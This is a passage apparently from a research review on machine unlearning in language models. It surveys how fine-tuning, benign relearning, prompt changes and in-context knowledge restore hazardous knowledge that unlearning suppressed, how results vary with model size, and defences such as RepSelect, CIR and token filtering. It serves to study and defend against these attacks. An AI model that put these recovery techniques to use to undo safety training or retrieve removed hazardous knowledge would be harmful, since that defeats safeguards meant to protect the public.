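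Larger models generally changed more. The researchers regressed the increase in score on the logarithm of parameter count, allowing for differences between model families. After five passes over the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001), 0.040 for the slanted answers (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the hidden behaviour (p = 0.129). If these are natural logarithms, going from 1.5B to 72B parameters adds about 0.24 to the score on dangerous requests, which is substantial on a scale that ends at 1.

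Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, with larger versions less vulnerable than smaller ones. For the two kinds of data that did not involve code, the estimated probability that this reversal was real was above 90%. Bowen and colleagues suggest that it may be a side effect of distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to corrupt. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size was significant for all three kinds of data at nearly every stage of training. However, developers usually work with a single model family, and the general trend may not hold within it.

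Earlier results were mixed too. According to Bowen and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) ran two poisoning experiments on instruction-following models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In the first, which taught models to label negative texts as positive, the smallest model did so 40% of the time and the other two nearly 100%. In the second, which aimed to make models produce useless output on new tasks, the 11B model was less affected than the two smaller ones. Three sizes from one family, with no error bars, are too few to establish how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning.

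This evidence is indirect because none of these models had unlearned anything. The experiment with dangerous requests is the closest match, because those models already had whatever knowledge they needed to answer, and fine-tuning undid the safety training that had taught them to withhold it. The other two experiments taught the models new behaviour. Size also mattered for the slanted answers, which suggests that larger models are better at learning from a few examples in general, as well as easier to push back towards something they already knew.

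### Why larger models might relearn faster

Bowen and colleagues propose two explanations, and both carry over to unlearning. The first is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. The second is that safety training may be easier to remove from a larger model. The equivalent for unlearning is that a larger model stores more knowledge, which unlearning suppresses weakly but leaves intact.

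If only sample efficiency mattered, size would help a model that never learned medicine as much as one that learned it and then unlearned it. The share of pretraining needed to reach parity would then fall at about the same rate for every method. If intact knowledge matters too, that share should fall faster for the unlearned model, because only that model has something to recover. Rathi and Radford found that it fell for every method, and more steeply for RMU. Sample efficiency probably accounts for much of the decline common to all methods, and intact knowledge for at least part of the extra decline with RMU.

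RMU's steeper decline may arise because the method leaves the knowledge in place at every size, not because it suppresses that knowledge less well in larger models. RMU edits three layers for the same number of steps at every size in this experiment, and undoing that edit may take a similar amount of text in a small model and a large one. If so, that text becomes a smaller share of the pretraining data as those data grow, even if the attack needs no fewer tokens. A filtered model, by contrast, has to learn medicine almost from scratch, and a larger one has more to learn before it matches an unfiltered model of the same size.

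Fine-tuning on text that contains none of the forgotten facts separates the explanations more cleanly, as the split-facts test does, because even a sample-efficient model cannot learn a missing fact from text that lacks it. Chen and colleagues' attack with the retain set alone meets this condition. Models unlearned with each method recovered something at both 1B and 3B, while models that had never seen the authors recovered nothing. This supports the intact-knowledge explanation at both sizes, but it doesn't show that the effect grows with size, since two methods rebounded more at 3B and two rebounded less.

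Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest why the suppression is so shallow. BLADE's forget loss stops acting on a token once the model's prediction there is uncertain enough. This protects the rest of the model, but they think it also changes the weights only just enough to hide the forgotten text, with no margin against an attacker. The same reasoning plausibly applies to NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the forget text becomes unlikely. Once the output looks right, these losses provide little or no gradient to change the places where the facts are stored.

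Rathi and Radford warn that sample efficiency could eventually become a problem for filtering as well, because a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful in its prompt. Filtering would then grow more effective with size up to a point and less effective beyond it, and the gap between RMU and filtering, which widened up to 1.8B, might stop widening or close. Rathi and Radford recommend testing this on models above 7B.

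### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may not need hazardous text to recover what a model has unlearned. In benign relearning, forgotten material returns after fine-tuning on data that do not contain it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, describe an earlier case in which researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on generic descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that had unlearned with a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. After fine-tuning on 200 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as history, geography and sport, with no overlap with the forget set, a measure of the forgotten knowledge rose from 15% to 58%.

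How closely fine-tuning text relates to the unlearned material seems to matter less for recovery than a benchmark called BLUR suggested. BLUR sorted fine-tuning data into closely related, loosely related and unrelated sets, and the closely related sets restored the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues pointed out that the sets differed in size and BLUR trained for one pass over each, so a larger set gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even meaningless placeholder Latin worked about as well. Using the highest recovery does favour the attacker, and it may somewhat overstate the effect of the weaker datasets.

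They propose that sentence form matters more than subject. To test this, they took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned TOFU's invented biographies and made it forget ten authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other used the same wording as the target questions to ask for the full names of different authors. On a measure of character-by-character overlap, the second set was about twice as similar to the target questions (0.45 against 0.23).

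Fine-tuning on the questions with the same wording restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, name questions about strangers brought the names back within a few updates, while questions about the forgotten authors brought back none, however long the fine-tuning lasted. Unlearning had probably taught the model to fail at a certain kind of question, and fine-tuning on that kind of question reversed the effect. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that recovery tends to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data has the same format as the data used for unlearning.

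Chen and colleagues explain the mechanism at the level of individual weights. In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

output_i = Σ_j W_ij × x_j

Here x_j is the activation on input channel j, and W_ij is the weight connecting it to output i. The gradient for W_ij is the gradient for output i multiplied by x_j, so the weight hardly moves if the fine-tuning text leaves channel j near zero. Harmless text can therefore reverse unlearning only where unlearning changed weights that harmless text also uses. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU make small changes to many weights, including many that harmless text uses.

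This may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless text sometimes fails to restore hazardous knowledge. In Dang and colleagues' experiment on Zephyr-7B, Wikipedia articles did not restore it, although five passages about the other hazardous subject did. The articles may have made little use of the weights that the researchers' method had altered. The argument is strongest when the attacker has no forget data, because training on forget data activates the channels that carry the forgotten material, and the weights behind those channels can then change again.

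Benign relearning also occurs with hazardous knowledge in a somewhat larger model. Chen and colleagues used RMU to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, lowering the model's score on it from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised the score to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The unlearning was mild, lowering MMLU by well under a point, so the result does not show what would happen after stronger unlearning.

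These results suggest that a company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning may not be able to rely on screening customers' uploads for dangerous content. A customer who uploads ordinary questions in a suitable format may partly restore the unlearned knowledge without meaning to, and nothing in the data would look suspicious.

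## Relearning from the prompt

An attacker who cannot fine-tune a model may still be able to restore unlearned knowledge through the prompt, without changing the weights. This is called in-context relearning, and it can happen in two ways. The prompt may help the model use knowledge that unlearning left in its weights, or it may supply the knowledge itself. In the second case, a model that had never learned the subject would do just as well. Better unlearning could prevent recovery from the weights, but it is much less clear how unlearning could stop a model from using information in its prompt.

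A model never trained on the hazardous knowledge, which is already needed to test for removal, would also show whether a prompt supplied the knowledge or brought out what remained after unlearning. If the same prompt helps both models equally, the prompt supplied the knowledge. Without such a model, researchers have to judge by what the prompt contains.

### Recovering knowledge still in the weights

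In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested simple prompt changes on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with RMU or LLMU. They reworded the test questions, translated them, or put five solved questions from another subject before them. They report that accuracy rose by as much as 1,750%, but this was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

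The scores start so low because the unlearned models often gave no usable answer. After LLMU, Llama scored 3.0% on WMDP biology, and the most effective prompt raised this to 37.4%, compared with 71.0% for the original model. Llama was right on 59% of the questions it answered without the prompt and 49% with it. Dividing each overall score by the matching accuracy shows that it answered about 5% of the questions without the prompt and about 77% with it. The prompt raised the score mostly by getting the model to answer, using knowledge it still had. RMU left less knowledge to recover this way. Zephyr's accuracy on the questions it answered was 39% without the best prompt and 32% with it, not far above chance.

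In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by scoring an unusable answer as a random guess. They tested eight unlearning methods on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 models, and most changes to the prompt, including five solved examples, recovered little knowledge. The exception was ELM (erasure of language memory), where one kind of irrelevant filler text raised a model's biology score from around 30% to 57.3%, close to the original Zephyr's 66.5%. The filler contained no biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. RMU held up against all the prompts, but Łucki and colleagues had already restored an RMU model's score by removing a direction from its activations.

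More targeted prompts recover more. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each token of a question contributes to the answer by deleting the token and recording the change in the answer's log probability:

contribution of token = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question without the token)

One study tested six unlearning methods on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When a model had forgotten a fact, it usually relied less on the words in the prompt that had supported the right answer before unlearning. Adding a short instruction to concentrate on those words recovered, on average, 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 31% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54% of those on WMDP biology.

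The WMDP figure is the weakest of these. Zhang, Qian and colleagues tried different subsets of the key words for each question, and WMDP questions have only four options. If one success was enough to count, three independent guesses per question would include the right answer to 58% of the questions by chance. Guessing is much less likely to explain the news and book results, because those questions had no answer options. The method would also be harder for an outside attacker to use, since the researchers identified the key words with the original model.

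Xu and colleagues got the opposite result on Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to zero, and putting five examples from that set in the prompt raised it to only 0.01%. With paraphrased prompts and a known jailbreak, it reached at most 0.03%. But fine-tuning on the retain set, without any forget data, brought accuracy back to 75.9%, so the knowledge was still there. Xu and colleagues class this model's forgetting as catastrophic. The prompts probably failed because the model could barely process text, rather than because the knowledge had been removed. Zhang, Qian and colleagues chose settings that kept their models useful, which probably explains much of the difference.

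### Supplying knowledge that the weights lack

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal would not control what a model can do. They define knowledge as any information available to the model, whether in its weights, in the prompt or in a source it can search. Their argument concerns only unlearning for content regulation, which they distinguish from unlearning for privacy, much as Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish unlearning from untraining. In-context learning is the ability to do a task from a description in the prompt without having trained on that task. They call it "ununlearning" when in-context learning is used to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had.

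Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X the questions it should no longer be able to answer. Their claim is that for a suitable prompt P,

M̂(P + X) ≈ M(X)

so that the unlearned model, given the prompt, answers about as the original did without it.

"UnUnlearning" gives the example of a model that has to forget tigers but still knows that cats have ears, eyes and tails, and that zebras are big, striped and gallop. Even if unlearning removes every trace of tigers, a user can write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras. Retraining from scratch would not help, because a model that had never encountered a tiger could also use the definition.

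Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They concede that filters have limits, partly because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Refusals can also leak information, since refusing to explain one recipe shows the user which recipe matters.

The paper contains no experiments, and its tiger example is an easy case for the argument because one sentence can teach a model that knows about cats most of what it needs to know about tigers. Many laboratory procedures depend on measured details that nobody could derive from general principles, so an attacker would have to supply far more than a definition. An attack on a computer program may be closer to the tiger case, because much of it follows from the program's code and ordinary programming knowledge.

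O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest version of the claim, in which the prompt contains the answer. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology forget set and had a language model write multiple-choice questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Their 6.9B models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. These models had learned little of the subject in pretraining, so they are close to the perfectly unlearned model that Shumailov and colleagues had in mind.

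Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, presumably because it scrambles the activations on hazardous text whatever its source. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstract, all the defences failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. The protection is therefore useful mainly to a company that does not release its model weights.

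### When the developer wants the model to use the facts

Some developers instead want a model to be able to use unlearned information when it appears in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, consider content that a model should not remember but may legitimately read, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a user's own records. A company might have to erase a customer's income from the model's weights and still want it to help when that customer pastes in a tax return.

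One study tested whether models can still use a fact supplied in the prompt after unlearning it. It used the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset and two models, Gemma-2B-IT (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B (8 billion). After unlearning 5% of the authors, each model answered questions about them with and without the relevant fact in the prompt, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. All six unlearning methods reduced the models' ability to use the supplied fact, and some eliminated it. After unlearning with RMU, the 2B model answered one question with repeated syllables even though the prompt contained the answer.

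Their remedy adds a third term to the usual loss:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss + λ_c × context loss

The context loss measures how much the model's predictions differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. The table shows scores before and after adding this loss to three methods. One of them, UNDIAL, trains the model towards adjusted predictions on the forget text instead of penalising the original ones.

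| Method | Model | Without the fact in the prompt | With the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2B | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| NPO | 8B | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| RMU | 2B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| RMU | 8B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| UNDIAL | 2B | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| UNDIAL | 8B | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The extra term restored almost all of the models' ability to use supplied facts. It weakened forgetting slightly for NPO and hardly at all for the other two methods.

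A model that had never learned about these authors could still understand a sentence about them, so RMU's score of zero means that it left the model worse off than if it had never learned about them. This is a defect when the information is a customer's tax return, but it is useful for hazardous biology because it blocks the attack that Shumailov and colleagues describe. A developer who adds the context term gives up that protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest deliberately using a filtered model's ability to learn from its prompt. A company could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

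RMU's protection may also depend on wording. Peng and colleagues reworded the supplied fact for one question, then rewrote it so that the model had to reason its way to the answer. The RMU model still produced nonsense. But every version contained the forgotten author's name, so the test does not show whether a description in neutral terms, such as "a big, striped cat", would bypass the protection.

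### Whether larger models are easier to teach in the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues' argument concerns models that are good at in-context learning, which generally improves with size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that larger models improve faster over the first few tokens of a passage and predict better by its 1,024th token, so they seem to need less context to detect a pattern. Larger models are also generally better at using long documents and at reasoning from general knowledge to specific conclusions. As models grow, an attacker should therefore have to supply less information in the prompt, and unlearning should give less protection.

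The prediction is probably right, but it applies mainly when the prompt contains only part of what the model needs. If the answer is in the prompt, a 6.9B model can already find it, and a larger model has little room to do better. A size effect should show up when the model has to combine several documents or fill in missing steps.

Some effects of context do not grow stronger with model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how related, irrelevant, random and false context changed the predictions of seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that the trend with size depended on the kind of context. None of this research concerns unlearned models.

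No published experiment seems to have tested unlearned models of one family at several sizes with the removed knowledge supplied in the prompt. Peng and colleagues came closest. With the fact in the prompt and no context term, the 8B model scored higher than the 2B model under all three methods in the table. That is the predicted direction, but the two models come from different companies, and the differences for NPO and RMU are small.

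The best evidence on how model size affects recovery of knowledge still in the weights is the experiment with invented biographies in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. Prompts containing the opening of a biography recovered more knowledge from the larger models than from the smaller ones, though all the models were very small.

Rathi and Radford warn that prompting could elicit hazardous knowledge from larger models trained on even the few hazardous examples that a filter misses. They cite the earlier case of GPT-2, whose English training documents occasionally contained a few words of French. Researchers could elicit basic French from the model by prompting it.

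### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to reconstruct information they no longer recall directly. As part of its definition of unlearning for such models, *REDaCT* (2026) requires that the reasoning neither reveal the forgotten information nor allow anyone to reconstruct it indirectly. This is a stricter goal than a low score on final answers.

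*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-14B with a Qwen-based reasoning model, also with 14 billion parameters, after applying RMU to both. The reasoning model's intermediate steps still contained sensitive material about WMDP questions. RMU and NPO also lowered the reasoning model's scores on math and science tests. Because both models are the same size, the comparison shows a problem with reasoning models but can't show whether it changes with size.

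It also leaves open whether the reasoning model recalled the sensitive material or worked it out. To find out, a researcher would need to remove facts that follow from others the model keeps, then check whether the model can deduce them. Deeb and Roger deliberately chose facts for their split-facts test that do not help a model infer one another, so a model could pass the test and still derive removed knowledge from what remains. No published study appears to measure this ability for hazardous knowledge at any model size.

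### What the attacker has to bring

One reply to the ununlearning argument is that an attacker who must supply the knowledge already has much of it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools: if a model can find a document online, a person could usually find it without the model. They designed their own test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so a model that answers them gives that person very little help.

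The reply does not apply to knowledge still in the weights, since the irrelevant filler that worked against ELM contained no biology. It is also weaker when the prompt supplies only part of the knowledge. Someone may have a paper but not understand it, or have ten papers but not know which details matter. A model that can explain the papers, identify what is missing and fill the gap from general science still gives that user real help. This help should grow with model size, so the reply is more convincing for the small models that researchers have tested than for the largest ones.

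Rathi and Radford give a different reason to think that removing knowledge would remain worthwhile in large models. A model that has to work out a hazardous subject from documents must do a lot of reasoning in text, which a monitoring system can read. If the model already knows the subject, it can answer in a sentence, leaving much less text to check. Monitoring helps only if the developer runs the model and can see its reasoning. Someone who has downloaded the weights can supply the documents and run the model without monitoring.

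## Methods designed to survive fine-tuning

Several research groups have designed methods to withstand fine-tuning by an attacker who has the weights. One type edits a trained model, as RMU and NPO do, but restricts which parts of its computation the edit can change. The other type is applied during training and is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of the released weights. Editing usually takes minutes or hours and works on any existing model. The training methods are supported by stronger evidence, but they take far more compute and only the developer who pretrains the model can use them.

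### Why relearning reverses ordinary unlearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that unlearning is vulnerable to relearning because of the directions in which it moves a model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model they mainly studied, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, along which these lists vary most from one piece of text to another. On hazardous text, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for a little each.

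The researchers measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component, and how much of that movement a relearning attack undid:

recovery ratio = movement undone by relearning / movement caused by unlearning

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all moved the activations mostly along the dominant components. Relearning often undid more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the minor components.

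Xiao and colleagues think the dominant components carry what hazardous passages have in common, such as their subject and style. Fine-tuning on any of the passages therefore pushes the activations for all of them back in the same direction. Minor components carry details specific to one passage, so the pushes from different passages tend to cancel. Under a simplified model of training, in which the weights change only slightly, they derive

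recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. When c × σ² × T reaches 3, the attack has undone 95% of the change along that component. A component with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3% by then, and needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%.

Their fix, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that only changes along the minor ones reduce the loss. They evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's split-facts test, holding out 20% of the questions. They applied the fix to RMU and to MLP breaking, which trains the multilayer perceptrons until their outputs on hazardous text no longer overlap with the original outputs. They also combined it with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant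 representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss.

The table shows accuracy after unlearning and after relearning. "Years" is the set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. In the last row, sharpness-aware minimisation, a weight-space method covered below, replaces the fix.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
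| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + minor components | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
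| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |

Most of the improvement on both WMDP subjects comes from CIR. The fix helps little on its own, but adding it to CIR helps further. Relearning restores 91% of the original model's margin over chance in cybersecurity and 64% in biology after RMU, compared with 20% and 4% after MLP breaking with both techniques. The fix may do so little alone because the same weights produce both the minor and the dominant components, so a loss that ignores the dominant components can still change them. CIR instead filters the weight update itself.

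A control experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the explanation based on dominant components. Subtracting those components lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning to 31.6%. Subtracting 32 middle-ranking components instead gave 36.9%, and subtracting 32 random ones gave 37.6%, both about the same as with CIR alone.

However, the test sets are small. The biology set has 144 questions, so the held-out fifth has about 29. The 3.3-point gain from adding the fix to CIR is therefore about one question. The cybersecurity gain is more convincing because it is larger and remained at about six points when the researchers compared models with the same accuracy before relearning.

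Another test used an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Against a model protected by both techniques, the attacker reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology, whereas a model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered completely. The attack is unrealistic, since someone who has the original model has no need to repair the unlearned one, but it is a good stress test.

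On Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in the study, relearning brought cybersecurity accuracy to 24.3% with the fix and 30.3% without it. On Qwen3-8B, the figures were 36.4% and 41.7%. The two models are almost the same size, but the accuracy gap between them is about twice as large as the effect of the fix.

### RepSelect

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach a similar conclusion by examining weight changes. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology for 50 steps, and measured how much of the weight change fell in the leading components of the activations. The top 50 components received 34% of the attacker's change and 33% to 41% of the change made by standard unlearning methods. These components also account for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless biology text and correspond to words such as "virus" and "the", so editing them damages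 general ability and is easy to undo.

In a simpler example on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers computed the weight change that would make the model forget that Paris is the capital of France. It overlapped by up to 84% with the change for another country's capital, but by only 7% to 10% with the change for a different kind of fact, such as that water contains hydrogen.

RepSelect removes most of this shared part before changing any weights. It works in four steps:

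1. Train a small temporary add-on to the model on the forget set for one pass, to bring out any behaviour that the model normally suppresses.
2. With the add-on active, pass through the forget set once and add up the gradients for the weights of each multilayer perceptron.
3. Find the top 512 components of that total gradient and shrink each one in proportion to its strength.
4. Apply the filtered gradient to the weights in a single update, and discard the add-on.

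If λ_i is the strength of component i and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512, the method multiplies component i by

λ_min / λ_i

The method shrinks the top 512 components, so that one 100 times as strong as the weakest of them keeps 1% of its size, and leaves the rest unchanged. It does this on both sides of the gradient, to the activations entering each layer and to the error signals coming back. Afterwards, only about 6% of the change falls in the 50 components the attacker uses most.

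Sondej and colleagues deliberately use a single update. Longer training lowered the forget scores further before an attack but left the model less resistant to attack, so they suspect that later updates are easier to reverse. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

Researchers compared RepSelect with five older methods, including NPO, SimNPO and RMU, on three kinds of knowledge and two kinds of unwanted behaviour. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a fixed small amount. An attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten passes on related material that did not contain the test answers, and the researchers recorded the highest probability per token that the model gave to the forgotten answers. RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

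That ratio depends heavily on how little the older methods achieved. NPO and RMU had barely begun to unlearn when they reached the limit on damage. The absolute figures are more informative:

| Model and forget set | Original model | After RepSelect | After fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WMDP biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
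| Llama-3.1-8B, answers about animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answers about animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

The biology results are good on Llama, where the attacked model's probability is about a fifth of the original's, but weaker on Qwen, where it is about half. For animal abuse, the attack leaves both models more likely to give the harmful answers than the original models were before any fine-tuning. RepSelect still beats the alternatives there, but it cuts the probability by only about 13% compared with attacking a model that had unlearned nothing. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions compound, since 0.87 to the 50th power is about 0.1%. However, that figure applies only to reproducing a 50-token answer word for word, and a paraphrase could be just as harmful.

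RepSelect also resists prompting. With five solved biology questions in the prompt, the original Llama scored 0.517, the NPO model 0.511, and the RepSelect model 0.001. A score so far below chance on a multiple-choice test suggests that the model also lost the ability to answer questions of that kind. It kept its general ability, scoring within one or two points of the original on MMLU.

An attacker who knew how RepSelect works and concentrated fine-tuning on the components it had edited recovered less than an ordinary attacker did. This is one possible adaptive attack, and Sondej and colleagues invite others to try more.

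The largest model in the study was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture of experts with 15.7 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. The study tested it against the fine-tuning attack but not the prompting or adaptive attacks. It has fewer active parameters than the two dense models, so the study provides little evidence about how robustness changes with model size.

### Layered unlearning and weight-space regularisation

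Another reason fine-tuning on a few facts restores the rest is that one mechanism often suppresses them all. Layered unlearning addresses this by dividing the forget set into parts, say A and B. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B, then unlearns both. This should leave it with one mechanism that suppresses A alone and another that suppresses A and B together. Fine-tuning on B removes the shared mechanism, but the other still suppresses A.

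The protection probably works in only one direction, since an attacker who fine-tunes on A would tend to undo both mechanisms and recover B as well. Dividing the forget set into more parts reduces this weakness but does not remove it. The method therefore works best against an attacker who has only a narrow sample of the material. Someone with a broad collection of papers on the subject would probably have text related to every part.

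Weight-space regularisation constrains the weights directly. One version rewards the unlearned model for moving far from the original weights, on the theory that a model close to them can easily recover the removed knowledge. Its developers tested it on image classifiers, which are much smaller than language models. Xu and colleagues' work on Yi-6B shows the danger of relying on distance, since the only learning rate that moved the model's activations far enough to prevent recovery also destroyed its general ability.

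Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) asks instead that small changes to the weights should not bring the knowledge back. In its usual form, it replaces the forget loss with

forget loss = worst value of L(θ + δ) over all small changes δ

where θ is the weights and L is the ordinary forget loss. In practice, the method takes a small step in the direction that most restores the knowledge, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. A relearning attack begins with just such a step.

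SAM gave mixed results in Xiao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to NPO left accuracy after relearning at 57.7% on cybersecurity, against 57.1% without it, and lowered it from 66.7% to 61.9% on biology. Adding it to MLP breaking alone helped more, lowering cybersecurity accuracy from 55.8% to 47.4%, but MMLU fell by almost four points. Combined with both MLP breaking and CIR, SAM lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.5%, which was better than the minor-components fix, but it did worse than the fix on the other two sets. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's gains as limited and inconsistent, which fits most of their results but understates the gain on cybersecurity with CIR. For most of these methods, being combined with CIR seems to matter more than which method is combined with it.

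### Filtering whole documents or single tokens

Pretraining data filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of the training data, so developers don't have to find it in the weights. The effect of filtering on what the model knows grows with model size, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford measured this as a compute slowdown. They took the filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much pretraining computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

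slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an ordinary model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Pretraining computation in these experiments grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a 1.8B model trained on filtered documents predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. With token removal, it matches an ordinary model with about 21 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, so the exact 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending the trend below the sizes that were trained.

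The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned from pretraining. An attacker's task is far easier than that figure suggests, because fine-tuning supplies concentrated medical text. Token removal was only 13 times as hard to undo by fine-tuning as RMU.

Token filtering does better than document filtering because hazardous and harmless material often share a document. A news story may have one paragraph on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole story. Rathi and Radford trained 521M-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. For the same loss on medical text, the token-filtered models predicted ordinary biology better than the document-filtered ones.

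The 1.8B models also did worse on tests closer to real use. They scored near chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams, with no noticeable drop in science subjects outside biology and medicine. On common health questions, graded by another language model, the models with token filtering answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the ordinary model.

Filtering needs a classifier to label the tokens. Rathi and Radford built theirs on a small model of 224 million parameters, trained partly on medical articles, and it agreed with their reference labels about 89% of the time. When they deliberately corrupted a small share of its labels, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate for labeling errors with a stricter threshold, which also removes more harmless text. A larger model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but general performance falls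 somewhat at every size. A stricter threshold may not work for offensive hacking, because so much of the surrounding text is ordinary programming.

Developers can still add refusal training to a model with token filtering, even though the model may know too little about a subject to recognise dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8B models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

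### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking, which *Beyond Data Filtering* introduces, lets the model train on hazardous text but confines what it learns to weights that the developer later deletes. In each layer, the researchers set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in one experiment one of 32 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the multilayer perceptron. Training then depends on how a classifier has labelled each example:

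| Label | Calculation of the output | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Uses the whole network | Only the weights set aside |
| Harmless | Switches off the weights set aside | Only the rest |
| Uncertain | Uses the whole network | All |

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The network was trained to work without them on harmless text, so deleting them does little damage. The developer can also keep a copy from before the deletion for trusted users, instead of pretraining a second model for them.

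The method's main advantage over filtering is how it handles mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved weights hold some knowledge of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those same weights, and the deletion removes what the model learned from it. The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They defined leakage as

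leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

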